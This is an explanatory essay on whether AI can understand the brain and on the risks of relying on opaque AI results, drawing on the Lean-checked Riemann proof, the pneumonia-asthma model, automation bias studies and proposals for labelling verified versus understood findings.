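Stanford Medicine's *Can we get along?* interviewed four neuroscientists about AI and people but did not ask whether AI will understand the brain. Ivan Soltesz came closest to answering this when he said that AI will eventually do everything people can, and sooner than we think. That would presumably include neuroscience. Lisa Giocomo stressed how quickly people apply what they know to completely new situations, though she expected AI to improve.

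The other two mostly discussed consciousness. Bill Newsome questioned whether science can fully understand it, since science describes things from the outside and experience exists only for the one who has it. If understanding the brain includes understanding consciousness, this problem would limit human scientists as much as AI, though people would still have the advantage of knowing what some of the states they are trying to explain feel like. Josef Parvizi thought an AI could be conscious as people are only if it had a humanlike brain and body and grew up among others, and he would call such an AI a cloned human. If he and the experience requirement are both right, no ordinary AI system could fully understand what pain is like, however well it predicted the activity of the neurons involved.

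### AI as a clue to the human mind

AI might help in a less direct way, if language models turn out to work on the same principles as the brain. In Mindscape's *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (2026), Sripada, a professor of philosophy and psychiatry, draws on the methods cognitive scientists use to study people and argues that language models think more like people than we suppose. Researchers can record and alter everything inside a language model, which they can't do with a person, so a shared principle would be much easier to find in a model.

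Neuroscientists disagree about how closely AI resembles the brain. One contributor to *AI, embodiment and neuroscience* thinks modern AI already works more like the brain than most people realise, at least on some tasks, while another is unsure how useful it is as a model of the brain.

In an August 2026 article that Neuroskeptic discusses, Sripada worries that if AI shows how the mind works, people may lose some of their awe of the mind. Neuroskeptic at first planned to reply that only some explanations reduce awe. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, seemed to hold a conversation but mostly repeated what people typed with small changes, so learning how it worked made it less impressive. When researchers look inside a modern language model, they find about as much complexity as its behaviour suggests, and Neuroskeptic expected the same of the mind.

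Neuroskeptic then rewrote the post because of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians were in awe of a machine with nothing mysterious in it, so explaining the mind needn't destroy our awe of it. Neuroskeptic now thinks the real threat to how we see ourselves is competition from AI. But the proof is weak evidence that AI will explain the mind, because the system may have found it by methods quite unlike a mathematician's. If so, we could learn how the system works and still know little about how mathematicians think.

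## The risks of using results that no human understands

An opaque result is a prediction, design or proof that works or is correct although no human can follow why. A correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no mathematician could follow would be an example. People can gain a great deal from such results, but the risk depends on the kind of result and on what someone has checked.

| Opaque result | Example | What a successful check guarantees | What remains unknown |
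|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | A warning that a patient will have a seizure | A success rate on cases like those tested | Whether the rate will hold for other patients, or after a change in treatment |
| Design | A circuit or drug that a program proposed | That it worked in the conditions of the test | Which parts matter, and when it will stop working |
| Proof | The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis | That the formal statement follows from the axioms of mathematics | Which ideas make it true, and what else they could prove |

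A circuit that Adrian Thompson produced in the 1990s is a good example of an opaque design. Thompson wanted a circuit that could tell a high tone from a low one. A program tried random configurations of one corner of a reprogrammable chip, kept the best, varied them and repeated this for thousands of generations. The final circuit worked, but it did worse when Thompson disabled certain cells, even though they had no wired connection to the output. It also did worse when he loaded the design onto a different part of the chip. His tests had shown only that the design worked in the corner where it was developed.

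### The Riemann proof and the four-colour theorem

A proof guarantees much more. The Riemann hypothesis limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. Let N(x) be the number of primes up to x, and li(x) a standard estimate of it (the area under the curve 1/ln t up to t = x). In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the hypothesis is true, then for every x from 2,657 upwards:

|N(x) − li(x)| < √x × ln x / 8π

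There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and by the formula, the estimate of that count is off by less than about 1.1 million. Mathematicians can now rely on this limit even for numbers far too large for any computer to test, whether or not they understand the proof.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November 2026 after months of work with the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) says this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). At 20 pages a day, that would take 34 years to read. Alpöge called the written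 version an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes four checks behind volunteers' certification of the proof the day after its release. Experts had already confirmed that the formal statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, is the Riemann hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves that exact statement, and not an easier one with the same name. Several separately written programs then accepted the proof, and two of these come with a proof, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false one. To be sure of the result, people need to understand one short statement and trust that several programs don't share the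 same flaw, but they don't need to read the proof's 17 million lines.

Mathematicians first faced this situation with the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring countries must differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take the smallest one.
2. It must contain at least one arrangement of countries from a list of well over a thousand.
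3. Any map that needs five colours and contains one of these arrangements can be turned into a smaller map that also needs five.
4. So the smallest map wasn't the smallest, which is a contradiction, and no map needs five colours.

A computer checked the third step for each arrangement on the list. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, recall that mathematicians debated whether Appel and Haken had proved the theorem or merely shown it to be true. They came to accept the proof partly because people had designed the strategy and could understand both the strategy and the program. Understanding the strategy didn't prevent human error, though. In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt found a mistake in the part that people had checked by hand, and Appel and Haken corrected it.

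Nobody has yet published a comparable outline of the Riemann proof. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) reports that on a first look the proof seems to draw on the Langlands program, a large set of links between number theory and other fields. Tao expects mathematicians to need some time to understand the proof, but notes that they can at least ask Alpöge questions.

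In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, whose ideas people can grasp and reuse. Writing about OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, they argue that a problem isn't really solved until people have both kinds of proof. Whether to call the Riemann hypothesis "solved" without an intelligible proof is partly a question of words, but there would also be a practical loss, because mathematicians value famous problems largely for the methods people invent while attacking them. Shortly before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that an AI-generated answer to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil it as a source of further advances. This could happen if, for example, young mathematicians expected little credit for finding a readable proof of a known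 result.

### Failures and errors that nobody notices

Outside mathematics, a result that no one understands can stop working without warning. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues tested networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on new ones from the hospitals that had supplied their training data. A network could identify which hospital system an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. About 34% of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, but only about 1% of those from another, so recognising the hospital was a good way to guess the diagnosis. At a new hospital this clue would be useless or misleading, but the network would still give a prediction that looked reliable.

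Someone who understands a method can often tell in advance where it will fail. Anyone who knows that d = ½gt² leaves out air resistance knows not to use it for a falling feather. A computer-checked proof can't fail in this way within mathematics, but it can when people apply it to the world. For instance, a proof that a pacemaker's software is safe covers only the heart behavior that the proof's makers described.

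Errors are also harder to spot when nobody knows roughly what the answer should be. If a program reports that a ball falls 441 metres in three seconds, a physics student will see that someone has misplaced a decimal point. A doctor has no such check on a risk score that combines thousands of measurements.

Expert review of each answer helps less than one might expect. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, the figures were 80% and 20%. These radiologists could check each suggestion against an image they knew how to read, so reviewers who have only the system's answer are in a weaker position.

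People can also miss errors in a result they are able to read. On the day Alpöge released the Lean proof, a colleague posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. Torres recounts that within hours several people had used AI models to identify problems in it. AI can therefore be better than people at finding errors, but if the same kind of system produces and checks a result, both may miss the same errors. The Lean volunteers avoided this problem by using checkers that work nothing like a language model.

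### The pneumonia patients with asthma

A well-known case of a model confusing correlation with cause comes from a 1990s research project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest at home. The most accurate model was a neural network. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it rated the one who died as the higher risk 86% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler statistical method.

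Another model, trained on the same data, produced rules that people could read. According to one rule, asthma *lowers* a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Rich Caruana and colleagues explained in 2015 that doctors knew asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The care worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients.

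Suppose that 10% of other pneumonia patients die, and that patients with asthma have a 5% risk in intensive care but a 25% risk at home. (These numbers are invented.) A model trained on the records correctly predicts 5% for asthma. A hospital that uses the prediction to decide whom to admit sends these patients home, and five times as many of them die. The model has estimated one quantity and the hospital needed another:

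- what the model estimates: P(death | asthma, with the usual care)
- what the hospital needs: P(death | asthma, if sent home)

Testing the model on new patients from the same hospitals wouldn't reveal the mistake, because those with asthma would also have gone to intensive care. The model correctly predicted how patients with asthma would do with that care, but not how they would do without it. The hospital would have made the prediction false by acting on it.

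The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients because, although they could have corrected it for asthma, they worried that it had learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. The 2015 paper describes a model that people can inspect. It adds up a separate score for each factor and for some pairs of factors. Trained on the records of about 14,000 patients, it was at least as accurate as the opaque methods the team compared it with. It also rated asthma as protective, along with heart disease and chest pain, which probably get people treated sooner as well. Doctors could see these scores and change them, but they could recognize the asthma score as misleading only because they already knew that asthma is dangerous. A readable model is therefore much less help where people know little about the causes.

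### Losing the skill to check, and believing that one understands

People who rely on a system may gradually lose the ability to judge it. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after doctors there began using AI to spot growths. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before and in 22.4% after. The two groups of patients may have differed in other ways, so the study doesn't prove that AI caused the fall. In a more direct experiment, which Heidari and Mohseni cite, people who had AI help while learning a new programming library later understood it less well and were worse at finding errors, and the help hadn't saved them much time.

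Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, expects institutions to make this problem worse. If an AI system does in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, a university may hire fewer students and buy more computing power. Its output would rise at first, but decades later few people would have the expertise to correct the systems. Whether this forecast comes true depends on what universities choose to fund. The loss of expertise would be easy to miss, because people who can check the systems seem unnecessary while the systems work.

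Researchers may also believe that they understand something when they don't. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett described three illusions that AI could encourage in science. When a model predicts a phenomenon well, scientists may think they understand it more deeply than they do, much as people overestimate how well they understand a flush toilet. They may think they are exploring every hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test. They may also think a system has no point of view, when its training data and designers have given it one. Messeri and Crockett did not measure how common these illusions are, but there are clear examples of how the first could arise.

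One risk involves the coloured maps that are meant to show which parts of an image a network relied on. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' trained parameters with random numbers. Some methods still produced nearly the same maps, so those maps couldn't have explained what the network had learned. A user would still have found them convincing, because they outlined the bird or dog in the image.

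A similar case arose in mathematics when OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes result with both a Lean proof and a written one. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the two proofs don't correspond. A reader who followed the written proof and knew that Lean had verified the result could wrongly conclude that Lean had verified the written proof.

### Brain stimulation and psychiatric drugs

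These risks would all arise if an opaque model chose treatments for the brain. In deep brain stimulation, implanted electrodes send regular pulses to a small region. Doctors use it mainly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease, and researchers have tried it for severe depression. With eight electrode contacts, 20 strengths, ten frequencies and five pulse lengths, there are 8,000 possible settings even if only one contact is active. No clinician can try them all, so a model that chose well would be valuable.

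Developers would need a way to measure such a model's success. A tremor often eases within minutes of a change in settings, but depression can take weeks to lift, so they might train the model on patients' daily mood reports. Stimulation sometimes makes people with Parkinson's disease impulsive or unnaturally elated. The model could count elation as recovery and choose settings that produced more of it. The patient might not complain, and a doctor who couldn't see why the model had chosen a setting would have little reason to question good mood reports.

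The model's stimulation might instead target a pattern of brain activity that accompanies low mood. If the pattern were a by-product of depression, stimulation could remove it and leave the patient just as depressed. Models of the brain can fit the data for the wrong reasons, as when a language model predicted activity in the auditory cortex from the length of words.

Psychiatric drugs present a problem much like the asthma one. The antidepressant bupropion can cause seizures, so doctors avoid giving it to people with epilepsy or bulimia. Medical records therefore show few people with these conditions taking the drug, and few seizures among the patients who did take it. A model trained on these records could classify bupropion as safe and recommend it to someone with bulimia. A psychiatrist would catch this mistake because the danger is well known, but might miss one that involved an unfamiliar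 combination of drugs.

Models of this kind can fail on new patients. In 2024 Adam Chekroud and colleagues used data from several clinical trials to train models to predict how people with schizophrenia would respond to antipsychotic drugs. The models predicted well for patients in the trial they had learned from, but did no better than chance for patients in other trials. A clinic that saw only the first results would have had good reason to buy software that might not work for its own patients.

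### The case for treatments that nobody can explain

In 2019 the philosopher Alex London argued that doctors should not insist on explanations from AI systems if that means using less accurate systems. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. Lithium has steadied the moods of people with bipolar disorder for decades, and researchers still aren't sure why. If doctors gave up every treatment that no one can explain, many patients would suffer needlessly.

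London also argues that explanations in medicine are often wrong. In the 1980s, doctors gave certain drugs to people who had survived a heart attack and had irregular heartbeats. Irregular heartbeats predict sudden death and the drugs suppress them, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. They learned that the drugs were causing deaths only when a randomised trial found that 7.7% of patients given either of two of these drugs had died, compared with 3.0% of those given a placebo.

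Trials can do this because they assign treatments at random. In the pneumonia records, the patients who received intensive care differed from the rest, so the effects of asthma and care were mixed together. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in every other respect, including those nobody has thought of, so a difference in deaths that is too large to be luck must come from the treatment. Researchers can learn this without any theory of how the treatment works.

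Trials also help protect against wishful thinking. After promising early studies of deep brain stimulation for depression, researchers running a larger trial implanted electrodes in 90 people and left some of the devices switched off. After six months, 20% of those who received stimulation had responded, compared with 17% of those whose devices were off.

This is a strong case, and it applies to AI. Researchers couldn't test each of 8,000 settings in a trial, but they could test the model that chooses among them. They would let the model choose for half of the patients and experienced clinicians choose for the other half, then compare how the two groups were doing a year later. If the model's patients did clearly better, it would be hard to justify denying it to similar patients just because nobody could explain its choices. London still wants regulators to restrict such systems to the specific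 tasks for which tests have shown them to be reliable.

The argument is weaker when the test was not a trial. Most medical models are tested on old records, and the pneumonia network would have passed that test. Even a good trial leaves rare harms undetected. If none of 300 patients has a seizure, the true rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate a trial of 300 patients would have no seizures about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). A trial also covers only the version of the model tested, and developers often change their models.

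When nobody knows why a treatment works, it can fail after conditions change, as happened with scurvy. In 1795 the Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice to its sailors, and the disease largely disappeared from its ships. In the 1860s the navy switched to West Indian limes, although its decades of success were good evidence only for lemons. People thought acid prevented scurvy, and limes are more acidic than lemons, but they contain much less vitamin C, which nobody had discovered yet. The mistake went unnoticed because steamships had made voyages shorter, so few sailors were at sea long enough to fall ill. Then scurvy broke out on an Arctic expedition in 1875, even though the men had lime juice.

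Although lithium's mechanism is described as unknown, doctors also know that the kidneys remove it, that the right dose is close to a poisonous one, and that dehydration or common painkillers can push its level in the blood too high. They can therefore measure the level and foresee when it will become dangerous. If a model chose a different combination of drugs for each patient, doctors would have little knowledge of this kind about each combination. London's argument justifies using an opaque treatment under the conditions in which it was tested, but people need some understanding to recognise when those conditions no longer hold.

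### Turning opaque results into understanding

The physicist Mario Krenn describes a future in which physicists can't understand computers' solutions as the "dystopia of future science". According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), he hopes that tools, perhaps AI tools, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

Krenn's own work gives some grounds for this hope. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) mention physics experiments that a program proposed and people at first dismissed as impossible. Krenn's group worked out why one surprising design succeeded. It arranged the paths of photons, or particles of light, so that nobody could tell which of two crystals a photon had come from, and this linked photons that had never met. The physicists could then use the idea in their own experiments. In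 a more recent example from mathematics, Tao notes that on the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and two colleagues released a readable proof, written with heavy AI assistance, about another set of fluid equations.

Those solutions were small enough for a few people to study as a whole. If the Riemann proof were split into 10,000 pieces of 25 pages, mathematicians could check every piece and still not see why the proof takes the route it does. Poincaré made the same complaint about merely verifying steps. Mathematicians need a much shorter argument, and nobody knows whether one exists. The number theorists who study the proof may find that most of it follows from a few new ideas, or that it is a vast collection of separate cases.

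Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has tried to teach people what a network has learned. In a study first appearing in 2023, Lisa Schut, Kim and colleagues searched for new chess concepts in AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game and plays far better than any human. They looked for directions in the network's internal activity that distinguished the line of play it chose from worse ones. They kept only concepts that a weaker version of the network could learn from example positions and that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

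Four top grandmasters then solved puzzles that illustrated the concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Each test had only about a dozen puzzles, so the smallest gain amounts to about one more correct answer. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier puzzles.

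The result is encouraging because the grandmasters got better at positions they hadn't seen, which memorising moves would not explain. But an answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, and a player can choose that move without being able to say why it is good. The grandmasters' comments suggest that they understood some of the ideas, though Newsroom America reports that it is hard to tell how completely. Go players have learned from machines in a similar way. Dharna and colleagues quote the AI researcher David Silver, who recalls that one of AlphaGo's moves in 2016 was so strange that players suspected the operator had made a mistake. Players now consider the move reasonable.

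Learning from a network is harder in science than in chess. A chess player can practise on thousands of positions and find out at once whether a move was right, but someone who learns an intuition about depression from a network may wait months to find out whether it helps a patient. Scientists also have to justify their conclusions to colleagues, which chess players don't need to do to win.

Heidari and Mohseni accept that much of what AI discovers will remain opaque for a while, and they propose rules for dealing with it. They assume that AI is better than people at the main tasks of science, so that their argument will still hold as AI improves. Under their rules, researchers should delegate a task to AI only if the scientific community can still understand, defend and contest the results and keep the skills to do so. The rules also require accountable people to decide which questions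 matter and what the findings mean.

They also separate *verified* findings, which have passed an accepted check, from *understood* findings, which people in the community can explain and defend. Anyone may use a verified finding, such as a drug that has passed its trials, but papers should state whether any human can explain it, and later papers that depend on it should say so. Funders should pay for the work of explaining verified findings, starting with those that many others rely on or whose failure would do serious damage. In an emergency, a democratic decision could suspend the requirement to understand.

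Science has often lost understanding and survived. Few researchers, for example, could do by hand what their statistical software does. But Heidari and Mohseni argue that the people who wrote the software still understood the calculations, so researchers with doubts could ask them, whereas there may be nobody to ask about an AI's results. AI can also judge the results, which earlier tools left to people.

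The reply is convincing where AI both produces and checks the results, but less convincing for the Riemann proof. People wrote the statement and the checking programs, and they can explain exactly why a false proof would fail. They do not yet understand the ideas behind the theorem, but they can still detect an error. In medicine, people could lose both understanding and the ability to detect errors, because no program can certify that a treatment will keep working. Explaining a model that sets brain stimulators is therefore more urgent than explaining the proof, by Heidari and Mohseni's own rule of priority.

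Their labels would be of little use if scientists could simply claim to understand what an AI system had found. Heidari and Mohseni would therefore ask scientists to defend the work without AI in talks, examinations and replies to reviewers. This resembles Turing's oral examination, except that the test is for scientists instead of a machine.
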